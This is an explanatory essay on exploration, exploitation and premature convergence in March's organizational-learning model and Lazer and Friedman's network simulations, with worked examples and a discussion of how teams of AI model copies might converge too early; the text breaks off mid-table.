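# Exploration, exploitation and premature convergence: models of how organizations learn, and what they imply for copies of one AI model

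## What does it mean for a group to settle on an answer too early?

How fast people working on the same problem learn from one another affects what the group finds. Suppose seven engineers in an industrial laboratory are looking for a way to run a production line at lower cost, and the head of the laboratory must decide how often they report their results to each other. With daily reports, nobody spends a week on something a colleague has already ruled out, and a good idea reaches everyone by the next morning. With reports every three months, the engineers repeat some of each other's mistakes, and a good idea may go unshared for weeks. But engineers who read every day that a colleague is ahead of them will tend to drop their own approach for the colleague's, and some of the abandoned approaches might have done better with another month of work.

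Organization theorists, philosophers of science and, more recently, AI researchers have studied this problem with formal models. The two best-known models are James March's, from *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), in which members of an organization learn from a common body of belief, and David Lazer and Allan Friedman's (2007), in which problem solvers copy their neighbours in a network. In both, faster learning leaves the group with worse answers in the end under some conditions.

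### Exploration and exploitation

Exploration means trying approaches whose value the group does not yet know, while exploitation means using or refining an approach it already knows to work. For example, an engineer who adjusts the speed of an existing production line is exploiting, while a colleague who tests a layout that nobody has built is exploring. March (1991) counted search, experimentation, risk taking and play as exploration, and refinement, production, efficiency and execution as exploitation. In *The Myopia of Learning*, Levinthal and March (1993) drew the distinction in terms of knowledge: an organization explores when it looks for knowledge it does not yet have, and exploits when it applies and improves the knowledge it has.

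Exploration and exploitation compete for the same hours and money, but a group needs some of each. A laboratory that only explored would run many experiments without getting good enough at anything to profit from them, while one that only exploited would become very skilled at something second-rate. For a single decision-maker, the theory of rational search treats the balance as an investment problem, in which each trial of an uncertain option gives up some return now for information that may raise returns later. March was concerned that organizations mostly set the balance by learning from experience, which favours exploitation.

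His reason is that the returns from exploitation are surer, come sooner, and fall closer to the person who acts. The engineer who adjusts the line's speed will probably gain a little, will know by Friday, and will see the gain in her own figures. The one who tests a new layout will probably fail and may wait a year to find out. Even a success may mainly benefit another plant. If both engineers do more of whatever has recently worked, the second will drift towards the first one's kind of work, though neither has decided that new layouts are a bad idea.

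The advantage also builds on itself. Practice makes the engineer better at running the old layout, so she earns more from it and has more reason to keep practising. After ten years she will get more out of the old layout tomorrow than out of a superior one she has never run, so if she compares only tomorrow's results, she will stay with the old one. Levinthal and March called this the success trap.

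Levinthal and March also described the opposite trap, in which an organization keeps replacing new ideas before they have had time to work. This can happen because most new ideas are bad, even good ones do poorly until people have learned to use them, and expectations fall more slowly than they rise. Levinthal and March nevertheless thought it more common for exploitation to crowd out exploration. They inferred this tendency from how feedback works, and a run of failures can still push a particular organization toward too much exploration.

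Sharing can also discourage exploration. Levinthal and March pointed out that the benefits of a successful exploration spread to everyone, while its costs and risks stay with whoever carried it out. Each firm is then often best off waiting to copy the others, and if they all wait, there is nothing new to copy. They were writing about competing companies, but engineers who can read each other's reports every morning have much the same reason to let somebody else try the new layout.

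### Local optima and rugged landscapes

A group that is still testing new things can also get stuck if it tests them one at a time. Say the seven engineers are considering three changes to the line: making goods in small batches, buying machines that workers can reset in minutes, and training every worker on several machines. Small batches alone would leave the old machines idle during frequent long resets. Quick-reset machines alone cost money and save little as long as the batches stay large. Training alone takes workers off the line to learn skills they won't use. With all three changes, the plant can make goods to order and stop paying for a full warehouse.

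Some invented scores illustrate the difficulty. Three yes-or-no choices allow eight set-ups. The present line scores 50. Any one change alone lowers the score to 45, and any two lower it to 40, but all three together raise it to 80.

| Changes in place | Number of such set-ups | Score | Best score one step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the present line) | 1 | 50 | 45 |
| One | 3 | 45 | 50, by undoing it |
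| Two | 3 | 40 | 80, by adding the third |
| All three | 1 | 80 | 40 |

The present line is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it even though a better solution exists. An engineer who starts with this line, tries each change separately and keeps only those that help will keep none. She will have good data for rejecting them, because each change on its own does make the line worse.

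Researchers often picture such a problem as a landscape in which each possible solution is a place and its quality is the height of the ground. The image goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright, who used it in 1931 for populations evolving towards better or worse adaptations. A rugged landscape has many peaks, or local optima, because the value of one choice depends on others. If each of the three changes had helped or hurt by a fixed amount regardless of the others, the landscape would have had a single peak, and anyone who kept making improvements would have reached it from any starting point. The production line has only two peaks. A problem with thirty yes-or-no choices has more than a billion possible solutions, and many of them may be peaks if the choices depend on each other.

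### Premature convergence

Now suppose the seven engineers each start at a different set-up, with none at the best one. Under daily reporting, they compare scores on the first evening. The highest is 50, so all seven adopt the present line. The next day each tries a change, sees the score fall to 45, and goes back. They will stay at 50 for as long as they work this way.

When reports are rare, each engineer works alone for the first weeks, testing one change at a time. The four who began with one change or none end up at 50. The three who began with two changes add the third and reach 80, and when the reports go round, everyone adopts their solution. The engineers, the starting points and the rule (keep the best thing you know of) are the same as under daily reporting. Daily reporting led the three engineers with the lowest scores on the first evening to abandon their solutions when they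 were one step from the best answer.

This is premature convergence, in which a group settles on one solution while better ones are still within its reach. The scores above were chosen to produce it, so they show only that it can happen. The formal models cover how often it happens and on what kinds of problem.

Settling too early is different from being wrong. If all seven engineers had started from the present line, able to make only one change at a time and unwilling to accept a loss, they could not have reached the 80-point solution however long they searched. A group can also hold seven bad answers without having settled on any of them. And a group that converges too early may settle on an answer that works well enough, as the 50-point line does. The problem is then hard to notice from inside the group, because nothing breaks.

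The group does have to agree eventually, because the plant can run only one way at a time and a group that argued forever would never collect the 80 points. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, use the term "transient diversity" for what a group needs, which is a variety of solutions that lasts long enough for good ones to turn up and then gives way to a common choice. After reviewing several families of models, they argue that almost anything that prolongs the variety improves the final answer but also delays it. They make exceptions for problems simple enough to solve by trial and error, and for teams whose members want different things. If the delay would be too long, for instance because the plant needs a working line by Friday, the head of the laboratory should ask for daily reports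 and accept the 50 points.

A group can also converge too early on a smooth problem if the early evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes scientists looking for the cause of a disease. If a mistaken idea happens to look good in the first studies and word of it spreads fast, everyone may adopt it and stop testing the alternatives, so no one gathers the data that would expose it. If word spreads slowly, a correct insight may stay for years with the few people who had it. The engineers' measurements, by contrast, were accurate from the first evening, and they went wrong because the three changes were interdependent.

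### What a simulation can show

It is very hard to prove that a real group converged too early, because someone would have to know which better solutions it could have reached. This is one reason researchers turned to agent-based simulations, in which a programmer creates simple artificial individuals, gives each a starting belief or solution and a few rules for searching and copying, and lets them interact step by step. The programmer also writes the problem, and so can check how far the group ends up from the best answer. Because chance affects the results, researchers run the program many times, then change one rule, such as how often the individuals see each other's results, and run it again.

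Researchers can use a simulation to find out what follows from its stated rules, which is useful because few people can work out in their heads what fifty individuals will do after a hundred rounds of copying. Philosophers of science call such a result a proof of possibility, meaning that the mechanism can produce the outcome, at least in the model. A simulation cannot establish that people or machines follow the rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers hold that anyone who wants to explain real events or base policy on such a model must first check it against observation. An easier test is to vary the numbers, the assumptions and the style of the model, and see whether the result still holds.

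The models in this field share some fairly strong assumptions, which Smaldino and colleagues list: solutions can be compared on one scale of quality, the problem is hard enough that one individual is unlikely to find the best solution alone, everyone prefers the best solution they know of and agrees on which one that is, and everyone is willing to share. The rule for copying matters as much as any of these. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) recount that Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested Lazer and Friedman's prediction on human groups in 2012 and found the opposite, with better-connected groups earning more. Mason and Watts explained that people copied each other only partly and with errors, which preserved some variety. The simulation was right about agents that follow its rules, but the participants did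 not follow them.

### Copies of one AI model

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of text. Given the right tools, it can also write code and run experiments. Training fixes a set of numbers, and a company can run many instances of the model with those same numbers at once. These instances, called copies here, differ only in their prompts (the instructions they receive), their contexts (what they have read and done so far) and the random sampling used to choose each word.

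Developers have begun to use copies as research teams. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on one training problem. Each had its own workspace, and all nine could post findings to a shared forum, upload code to a common store and send ideas to a server that returned a score. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) gave a team of agents built on a single model a fuller set of shared notes: the best program found so far with instructions for reproducing it, a log of every completed experiment, a forum for proposals and criticism, and lists of directions that had failed. Sharing can also help exploration, since an agent that knows which directions have failed can try others instead.

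Two features of such teams make models from 1991 and 2007 relevant again. The first is that a copy can read a colleague's findings and download the code before its next experiment. In a human organization, a good deal of variety survives by accident, because people miss meetings, distrust a rival's results and need months to learn a new method. The second is that copies start out alike. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists who all had the same purely intellectual motives might all pursue whichever line of inquiry looked most promising at the start, and copies share far more than motives. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, warn that discussion among agents built on the same model can amplify the leanings they have in common, even when each agent has a different role. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong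 Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's experiment, suggest that thousands of copies could in principle work in parallel.

When Anthropic ran its experiment without giving each copy a different starting point, the copies "all quickly settled on similar ideas" and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers' best attempt. There is some reason to call this convergence premature, because another team with the same model and tools reached better solutions when each copy was given just a vague hint about where to begin. The evidence is limited, since each condition had only one team of nine.

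A narrow range of ideas is weak evidence that a group has missed a better one. In a later project, Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to cure other models of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and 98% of the methods they proposed used one published technique. That figure alone doesn't show whether the agents missed a better method or picked the best one early. Chen and colleagues compared research proposals from groups of agents organized in five ways. The groups of experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals and also the highest-rated ones, at 8.50 out of 10, compared with 7.88 for the groups of junior researchers, whose proposals varied most.

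Whoever runs such a team faces the same decision as the laboratory head, but the team's members are nearly identical and their reports arrive immediately. The models of March and of Lazer and Friedman suggest that many copies of one AI model that share their findings instantly will settle on good answers while better ones are still within reach. Will they, and if so, how can their work be organized to prevent it?

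## Why do slow learners improve what an organization knows in March's model?

The model that made March's 1991 article famous (a second one concerns firms competing for first place) describes an organization whose members hold beliefs and adopt others from its rules and customs. Unlike the engineers on the production line, who could test a change and measure its effect, these members never test their beliefs or find out directly which are true. The organization still ends up knowing more than its best-informed member knew at the start, and it usually learns most when its members adopt its beliefs slowly.

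### The rules

Reality in the model is a list of 30 values, each either 1 or -1 with equal probability. The values could represent the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions about a market, such as whether customers will wait a week for delivery. Each of the 50 members has one belief per question, which can be 1, -1 or 0 (no opinion). The simulation draws these beliefs at random with equal chances, so an average member starts right on ten questions, wrong on ten and undecided on ten.

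The organization has its own list, the organizational code, which stands for its procedures, norms and received wisdom. All 30 entries start at 0. In every period, the members and the code learn from each other.

In each period, a member whose belief on a question differs from the code switches to match it with probability p, the adoption rate. This chance applies separately to each question, so a member who disagrees with the code on ten questions will switch on about one of them in a period if p is 0.1, and on about nine if p is 0.9. Where the code is still at 0, members keep their beliefs.

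The code learns only from members who know more than it does. In each period the simulation counts how many of the 30 questions each member has right and picks out everyone with a higher count than the code. On each question it then compares the code with the majority view in this better-informed group. If the two agree, the code stays as it is. If they differ, the code keeps its old value with probability

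(1 - q)^k

where q is the code-learning rate and k is the number of people in the group who differ from the code on that question minus the number who do not. With q = 0.5, a margin of one person changes the code half the time, and a margin of three changes it seven times in eight. With q = 0.1, even a margin of ten leaves the old value in place about one time in three.

Members influence each other only through the code, and no one checks a belief against the facts ("Neither the individuals nor the organizations experience reality," March wrote). The simulation uses reality only to decide who belongs to the better-informed group. The organization must therefore be able to tell which members are right more often, but not which of their beliefs are right. A firm might roughly identify these members by looking at whose projects succeed, though people also succeed by luck.

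That much is enough for the organization to learn. Chanda and McKelvey (2018) reran the model with q = 0.5 in *A Computational Study Explaining Processes Underlying Phase Transition* and followed the code through its first periods. The code starts with nothing right, so almost every member counts as better informed. The majority among 50 people with random beliefs is wrong as often as it is right, so after one round of learning the code has about 40% of the answers right and 40% wrong. A member now needs more than twelve correct answers to influence the code, and only about one in six starts with that many. These members are right more often than they are wrong, and their mistakes mostly fall on different questions, so the majority among them is more reliable than any one of them. After the second round the code has 60% of the answers right and 32% wrong.

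### Fast learners, slow learners and mixtures

March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting and averaged the results. Every run ends with the code and all 50 members holding identical beliefs. Nothing can change after that, because no member knows more than the code, so the code has nobody left to learn from. On average, runs with higher learning rates reach this point sooner. The runs differ in how many of the shared beliefs are true.

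Organizations whose members adopted the code's beliefs slowly ended up knowing more, and those that combined slow members with a fast-learning code did best by far. A member who adopts the code's view usually gains, because the code is closer to the truth than the average member. But the code can learn only from people who disagree with it, and every adoption removes some disagreement. If members give up their beliefs slowly, the code has time to take up the true ones before they disappear. March counted this survival of different beliefs as exploration, although no one in the model tries anything new.

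March then divided the members into fast learners, with p = 0.9, and slow learners, with p = 0.1. For any given average rate, the mixed organization ended up knowing more than one in which everyone learned at that rate. Chanda and McKelvey give exact figures for both kinds of organization, from 10,000 runs per setting with q = 0.5. The figures are the share of the 30 answers that the code has right at the end.

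| Average adoption rate | Everyone at this rate | Mix of 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.817 |
| 0.3 | 0.771 | 0.809 |
| 0.4 | 0.748 | 0.797 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.786 |
| 0.6 | 0.717 | 0.772 |
| 0.7 | 0.707 | 0.756 |
| 0.8 | 0.698 | 0.727 |

The differences are moderate. A uniform organization gets about 24 of the 30 answers right at an adoption rate of 0.2 and about 21 at 0.8. Even 21 is well above the roughly 16 that the best-informed of the 50 members can expect to start with, so fast learning reduces the gain from pooling members' beliefs but doesn't eliminate it. Mixing fast and slow learners still gives a worthwhile advantage. When the average rate is 0.6, five in eight members of a mixed organization are fast learners, yet it ends up knowing as much as a uniform one at 0.3.

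Slow learners produce most of this advantage, but fast learners benefit from it. March looked at what each group knew after 20 periods, before everyone agreed. The fast learners knew more than the slow ones because they had already copied a code that the slow learners' odd beliefs were helping to improve. They also knew more with slow colleagues than without them, while slow learners gained nothing from having fast colleagues. A member who wants accurate beliefs soon therefore does best to adopt the code quickly while others adopt it slowly. March saw no obvious reason for members who choose their own learning rates to choose low ones. Levinthal and March's companies are in much the same position, since each waits for a competitor to pay for exploration.

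### A race between the code and the dissenter

Averages over thousands of runs show that slow adoption helps, but it is hard to see from them why it helps as much as it does. In *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, the physicist Jo (2024) simplified the model until he could solve it with algebra. In his version, reality is a single question, and every belief about it is either right or wrong. Suppose the code and all the members except one are wrong. In each period, the code adopts the dissenter's belief with probability q, and the dissenter adopts the code's belief with probability p.

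Call the chance that the organization ends up with the right answer P. With probability q, the code takes up the correct belief in the first period. Everyone will then adopt it sooner or later, so the organization ends up right. (This holds even if the dissenter gives in during the same period, because each side responds to what the other believed at the start of it.) With probability (1 - q)p, the code fails to learn and the dissenter gives in. No one holds the correct belief any longer, and it is lost for good. With probability (1 - q)(1 - p), neither happens, and the next period begins from the same position, with the same chance P of ending well. Therefore

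P = q + (1 - q)(1 - p)P

and solving for P gives

P = q / (p + q - pq).

With q = 0.5, the chance is 0.5/0.55, or 0.91, when adoption is slow (p = 0.1), and 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, when it is fast (p = 0.9). For a dissenter who adopts everything at once (p = 1), the chance is q. The number of colleagues who share the mistake makes no difference, since the dissenter is the only source of the correct belief.

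In the formula, the organization ends up right if the code learns from the dissenter before she adopts the code's belief. A low adoption rate p gives the code more chances to learn from her. At p = 0.1 a dissenter holds out for ten periods on average, while at p = 0.9 she has usually adopted the code's belief after one.

If the code had been right from the start, every member would have ended up right at any adoption rate, and faster adoption would only have got them there sooner. Fast adoption spreads true and false codes equally well, but a true code would have prevailed anyway, whereas a false one may prevail only because the last dissenter gave in early. Jo traces the harm from fast adoption to this asymmetry. The formula describes only the organization's final state, so it doesn't count reaching that state sooner as a benefit.

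Jo's solution for two dissenters also explains why a mixture beats a uniform group. If both adopt at a rate of 0.5, and q is again 0.5, the organization ends up right with probability 0.76. If one adopts at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the average rate is the same, but the probability rises to 0.91. The organization loses the correct belief in a single period only if it converts both dissenters in that period, which has a chance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the uniform pair and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the mixed pair. In general, rates of p + d and p - d multiply to p² - d², which is always less than p². The fast dissenter adds almost nothing, since the probability would still be 0.91 to two decimal places with the slow dissenter alone.

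### Why a fast-learning code can do harm

The simplified model contradicts the original in one respect. The table shows the chance of ending up right, calculated with Jo's formula for a single dissenter.

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| q = 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

In every column, a faster-learning code improves the organization's chances, most of all where members adopt fast. March, however, found that a faster code helps only when members adopt slowly. When they adopt quickly, his organizations ended up knowing more if the code learned slowly.

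The disagreement comes from the number of questions. With only one, a member who knows more than the code must have the right answer, so the code can change from wrong to right but never back. With 30, members join the better-informed group based on their total score, so someone with 14 correct answers may also have nine wrong ones, which the code can copy.

March reported this pattern without explaining it, but his rules suggest a reason. In the first round, when nearly everyone counts as better informed, the majority view on each question is no better than a coin toss. A code with q = 0.9 usually changes to match even a narrow majority, so by March's formula it fills more than nine-tenths of its entries in that round, about half of them wrongly, while a code with q = 0.1 fills only about a third.

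If members adopt at 0.9, they soon give up almost every belief that conflicts with these early entries, including the true ones. The best-informed members have one round to correct the code before it starts to overwrite their beliefs. A slow code leaves most questions open at first, and members keep their own opinions on them. By the time the code fills in an entry, it is drawing on a smaller and better-informed group, and since narrow majorities rarely change it, it mostly adopts beliefs that many in that group share. When members adopt slowly, a slow code matters much less, because enough dissenters remain to correct a fast code's early mistakes.

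So March's advice to an organization depends on which learning rate it can change. If its members adopt new rules quickly and it can't slow them down, it should rewrite the rules more slowly. If it can get members to hold on to their own views for longer, it can rewrite the rules as soon as someone better informed disagrees with them.

### Newcomers and a changing reality

An organization can also get dissenting beliefs from outside. March added turnover by giving each member a fixed chance per period of being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. Newcomers know less than the people they replace, so turnover always lowered the members' average knowledge. When adoption was slow, turnover also lowered the code's knowledge, because members left before the organization had used what they knew. But moderate turnover raised the code's knowledge at period 20 when adoption was fast.

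The newcomers' beliefs help because they are different, though most of them are no better than guesses. A member of long standing knows a good deal, but nearly all of it is already in the code. A newcomer is usually wrong where she disagrees with the code and occasionally right, and the code can learn from her only if her total score is higher than its own. March pointed out that the benefit depends on how the organization recruits. If it hires people who already think as it does, it gets much less exploration from the same turnover. (Dividing an organization into groups that have little contact is another way to keep beliefs apart.)

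Turnover can have only a small effect. Jo calculated how likely the only member of an organization is to be right after two periods, if the member starts out right and the code starts out wrong. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the best turnover rate raises this probability from 0.51 to 0.52. With p = 0.4 and the same q, any turnover lowers it.

Turnover matters far more when reality changes. March let each of the 30 answers flip with probability 0.02 per period, so about three changed every five periods. He set both learning rates at 0.5. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose for a while, then fell until the code was right no more often than a coin toss, and after that it varied at random.

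An organization that has converged cannot detect changes in the right answers. Its members agree with the code on every question, so when an answer flips they all become wrong together, and no one knows more than the code. If each answer has a 2% chance of flipping per period, the organization's lead over guessing shrinks by 4% per period and halves about every 17 periods. March found that knowledge starts to decline even before full agreement, once too little variety remains for the code to learn as fast as the answers change.

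With turnover of 0.1, or about five newcomers per period, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout the simulation. Some newcomers happen to hold the new answer to a question that has flipped, and those with a high enough total score can pass it on. In Jo's one-member version, too, the best turnover rate is always above zero when reality changes, and it rises as the changes become more frequent. Even at the best rate, an organization generally knows less when reality changes quickly than when it changes slowly.

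Turnover creates the same conflict of interest as slow learning. Long-serving members benefit from a code that stays up to date because other people leave. March expected these members to try to secure permanent positions for themselves while denying them to others.

### Replications and extensions

March published graphs of his results and a description of the model's rules, but not the computer program. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, rebuilt the model from the description and found that the description did not match the program behind the published results. Chanda (2021), in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary*, reports that their first attempt failed to reproduce the graphs. March then gave them his program, which had three features that the article either left out or contradicted. When they removed these features, March's theoretical findings became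 stronger.

Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, also followed the published rules but ran each setting 10,000 times instead of 80. They confirmed that organizations end with the most knowledge when members adopt the code's beliefs slowly and the code learns fast, and that mixed groups do better than uniform ones. Their conclusions held when they varied the number of questions from 25 to 35, members from 40 to 60, and q from 0.4 to 0.6. The order of the curves in March's graphs is therefore more reliable than their exact heights. Sasanka Chanda took part in all of these replications, but Jo's algebra separately supports the benefits of slow adoption and of mixtures.

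Chanda and colleagues also found that March's main result can reverse when members start with more false beliefs than true ones. In March's model, members start with equal numbers of each. Chanda and colleagues overwrote 15% of each member's beliefs with false ones, which left the average member right on 28% of the questions and wrong on 43%. Groups made up mostly of fast learners then ended up knowing more than groups made up mostly of slow ones, though both did badly. The code finished with about 35% of the answers right when the average adoption rate was 0.8, and about 17% when it was 0.2. The researchers estimate that fast learners gain the advantage once the false beliefs added to March's starting point reach about 10%.

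The first majority vote explains most of this. When false beliefs are more common than true ones on every question, a vote of all 50 members is usually wrong, and after one round the code is wrong on 84% of the questions and right on only 7%. Chanda and McKelvey showed that the code has trouble recovering. Almost any member now counts as better informed than the code, so badly mistaken members keep influencing it, and after the next round it is wrong on 87%.

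Members lose true beliefs for as long as they keep learning from such a code, so the groups that stopped learning sooner kept more of them. In the groups with mostly fast learners, the fast and slow members reached the same level of knowledge after about 8 periods, when the slow members still had 23% of the answers right. In the groups with mostly slow learners, this took about 30 periods, and by then the slow members were down to 14%.

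Slow learning thus helps in March's model only if members make different mistakes. If they mostly share the same ones, the majority spreads those mistakes, and more time makes the result worse. Variety alone is not enough, because members can disagree on many questions and still be wrong more often than right.

Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, extended the model with the help of March's original program. He reproduced the basic results, then changed how the organization worked and ran each version for 200 periods. His results may reflect some of the undocumented features that Chanda and Miller later found, though those features seem to have weakened March's findings rather than produced them.

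With a fixed reality, Rodan's organizations knew most when about 1% of their members left in each period. The gain from the best turnover rate averaged 8% with a fixed reality and 42% with a changing one. Slow adoption was better when very few members left, as March had found, but fast adoption was better when turnover exceeded about 3% per period with a fixed reality, or 10% with a changing one.

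In Rodan's explanation, fast adoption had done harm only by driving out variety, which newcomers now supplied. Part of the reversal probably arises because he measured success by the members' average knowledge, and newcomers, who start out knowing nothing on balance, catch up sooner if they adopt the code quickly. Still, the reversal means that March's advice to keep adoption slow applies mainly to organizations with little turnover and no other steady source of new beliefs.

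Random guessing can be such a source. Rodan let members occasionally replace a belief with a guess, even on questions that everyone considered settled. This improved what the organization knew as long as it did not happen too often, and with enough guessing, slow adoption was again no longer the best policy. He also tried letting members guess only where the code contained no belief. With fast adoption and a fixed reality, this rule soon permitted only about one attempt in 150, because the code contained a belief about almost everything. When reality changed, only unrestricted guessing kept the organization learning, because the restricted rule prevented members from questioning the beliefs that had gone out of date.

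Rodan also tested March's assumption that the organization can tell which members know more than it does. He had the organization use length of service instead of knowledge to choose some of the members who shape the code. With a fixed reality this did little harm at first, because members who have been there longer do know more. With a changing reality, what the organization knew fell steadily as it gave seniority more weight. When it chose by seniority alone, it learned nothing, even with a fixed reality. He then varied how much members had to know to influence the code. In a changing world, learning collapsed once he admitted members who knew no more than the code did. Slow learners are useful only if the organization can recognize which of them to learn from.

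### Slow learning from experience

Slow learning can also help when an organization does observe reality, though for a different reason. *Cautious Exploitation*, a later paper in *Organization Science*, models a single organization that chooses one of 100 options in each of 100 periods. Each option has its own fixed chance of success, which the organization does not know. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0. The organization begins by assuming that every option succeeds half the time. After each try, it moves its estimate for that option towards the result by a fraction called the learning rate. A rate of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way, and a rate of 1 replaces it with the latest result. A separate setting determines how often the organization tries an option other than the one it currently rates highest.

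The best policy in these simulations was to learn at a rate of 0.1 and always choose the option with the highest estimate. An organization that did this earned 21% less than it would have by choosing the best option every time. The worst policy combined the same slow learning with the highest level of deliberate exploration, and it earned 44% less. The fastest learners earned about 32% less however much they explored.

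The best policy did best because organizations using it kept a good option once they had one. They typically tried only seven or eight of the 100 options and settled on one at about the 90th percentile. With more exploration, organizations often found a better one. After an option succeeds ten times in a row, an organization with a learning rate of 0.1 has raised its estimate of that option from 0.5 to 0.83. A single failure lowers the estimate to 0.74, so the organization keeps choosing the option. At a learning rate of 1, the same failure lowers the estimate to zero and the organization switches to another option. Among organizations using the best policy, almost all of those that chose an option in the top tenth in period 99 chose it again in period 100. With slow learning and the most exploration, fewer than 5% did.

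Slow learning protects this organization from bad luck, while in March's model it protects a group from agreeing too soon. The result supports March's general point that fast learning can do harm, but it doesn't test his explanation, because a single decision-maker has no group members whose differing beliefs could be lost. It also shows that an organization can change its beliefs slowly and still exploit almost all the time. When poor results eventually lower its estimate of the current option below that of an alternative, it switches without any policy of exploring.

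The advantage depends on results being noisy. The paper contrasts this with Edison's search for a lamp filament, in which one test was enough to show whether a material gave enough light. In such a search there is no bad luck to average out, and an organization that always stays with the best option it knows will stop at the first one that seems satisfactory. It must explore deliberately to find anything better. Search on a rugged landscape is usually like Edison's, since the searcher can measure each solution accurately but has far too many to try.

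## Why do well-connected networks find worse solutions in Lazer and Friedman's simulations?

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), Lazer and Friedman simulated agents who can test solutions themselves and measure each one exactly, unlike the members of March's organization. The agents copy their neighbours in a network instead of learning from a common code. When Lazer and Friedman varied the pattern of links, groups in which good solutions could spread quickly did better at first but worse in the end.

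In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, a 2005 working paper version of their 2007 article, Lazer and Friedman likened the well-connected network to the hare, which starts fast, and the poorly connected one to the tortoise, which wins. One sentence in the 2007 article's discussion section mistakenly reverses the short-run and long-run results, but the article's abstract and graphs agree with the working paper.

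### The NK landscape

Lazer and Friedman needed a large supply of problems with many local optima, so they used the NK model, which theoretical biologists developed to study how genes act together. A solution in this model is a string of N digits, each representing a yes-or-no choice. With three choices, for example, 011 means no to the first and yes to the other two. The value of each choice depends on K other choices.

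Each choice contributes a random number between 0 and 1, and the score of a solution is the average of its N contributions. If K = 0, a choice has two possible contributions, one for no and one for yes. If K = 1, it has four, because its contribution also depends on one other choice. On the production line, small batches might contribute 0.9 with quick-reset machines and 0.2 without them, while large batches contribute 0.5 either way. In general, a choice has 2^(K+1) possible contributions. The program draws these numbers when it creates a landscape and then keeps them fixed.

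Lazer and Friedman mostly used N = 20 and K = 5, which gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible solutions. Changing one choice replaces its own contribution and, on average, the contributions of five other choices that depend on it. The remaining 14 contributions stay the same, so solutions that differ in one choice usually have similar scores. It is therefore reasonable to look for a better solution near a good one, though the search may end on a peak that is far from the highest.

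K sets how rugged the landscape is. With K = 0, it is smooth and has a single peak. With K = 19, changing one choice replaces all 20 contributions, so the new score is unrelated to the old one. A solution is a peak if it scores higher than the 20 solutions that are one change away from it. The chance of this is 1 in 21, so such a landscape has about 50,000 peaks.

Lazer and Friedman also divided each score by the highest score on the landscape, so that the best solution always scored 1, and raised the result to the eighth power. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) adopted this step and explain it in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*. A solution 90% as good as the best scores 0.43, and one 80% as good scores 0.17. This does not change which of two solutions is better, so it has no effect on what the agents do. But it greatly widens the gaps between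 good solutions, and so between the groups that settle on them. The order of the networks in these simulations is therefore more meaningful than the size of the differences between them.

### How the agents search and copy

Each simulation has 100 agents, each starting with a random solution. In every round, an agent looks at its neighbours, the agents it is linked to. If the best of them has a higher score, the agent copies that neighbour's entire solution. Otherwise, the agent flips one random digit of its own solution and keeps the change only if it raises the score.

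An agent thus explores only when no neighbour has a higher score. It also never accepts a lower score, so it can leave a peak only by copying a neighbour with a higher one.

Lazer and Friedman compared several kinds of network, with the line and the full network at the extremes. The line links each agent to the next agent on either side and has 99 links in all. The full network links every agent to every other and has 4,950. The average path length is about 34 steps in the line and 1 in the full network. A solution found at one end of the line needs 99 rounds of copying to reach the other end, while in the full network everyone can copy a new solution in the next round. Lazer and Friedman ran the simulation on 1,000 different landscapes and averaged the scores of all the agents.

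### Three agents and three choices

A problem small enough to work by hand shows how additional links can keep a group from reaching the best solution. It has three choices, with the following payoffs.

| Solution | Payoff | Best payoff one change away |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 6 | 3 |
| 001 | 3 | 6 |
| 010 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 3 | 6 |
| 011 | 5 | 10 |
| 101 | 4 | 10 |
| 110 | 4 | 10 |
| 111 | 10 | 5 |

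The two peaks are 000, with a payoff of 6, and 111, with a payoff of 10. Agent A starts at 000 (payoff 6), agent B at 011 (payoff 5) and agent C at 010 (payoff 2). In each round, all three act simultaneously.

In the full network, B and C both see that A has 6, so they copy 000, even though B is one change away from the best solution. A has no better neighbour to copy, so it tries a change, but no single change from 000 is an improvement. All three are now at 000 and will stay there.

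Now arrange the agents in a line, A-C-B, with C in the middle. C sees A's 6 and copies it. B sees only C, which had 2 at the start of the round, so B searches. One of its three possible changes leads to 111 and the other two make things worse, so B has a one-in-three chance of reaching 10. If it succeeds, C copies it in the next round and A in the round after that. If it fails, B sees that C now has 6, copies 000, and the best solution is out of reach for good. The expected final payoff is

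(1/3) × 10 + (2/3) × 6 = 7.33,

compared with 6 in the full network. The missing link between A and B gave B one round to search before A's solution reached it.

Delay can do the same work as a missing link. Suppose the agents are back in the full network but search separately for r rounds before they start to compare. B has a one-in-three chance of finding 111 in each round. C can get there too, by way of 011 or 110, unless its first change takes it to 000, where it gets stuck. For r of at least 1, the chance that neither has found 111 after r rounds is

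(2/3)^r × [1/3 + (2/3)^r].

If either of them has found it, everyone ends up at 10, and otherwise everyone ends up at 6.

| Rounds of separate search | Chance that someone has found 111 | Expected final payoff |
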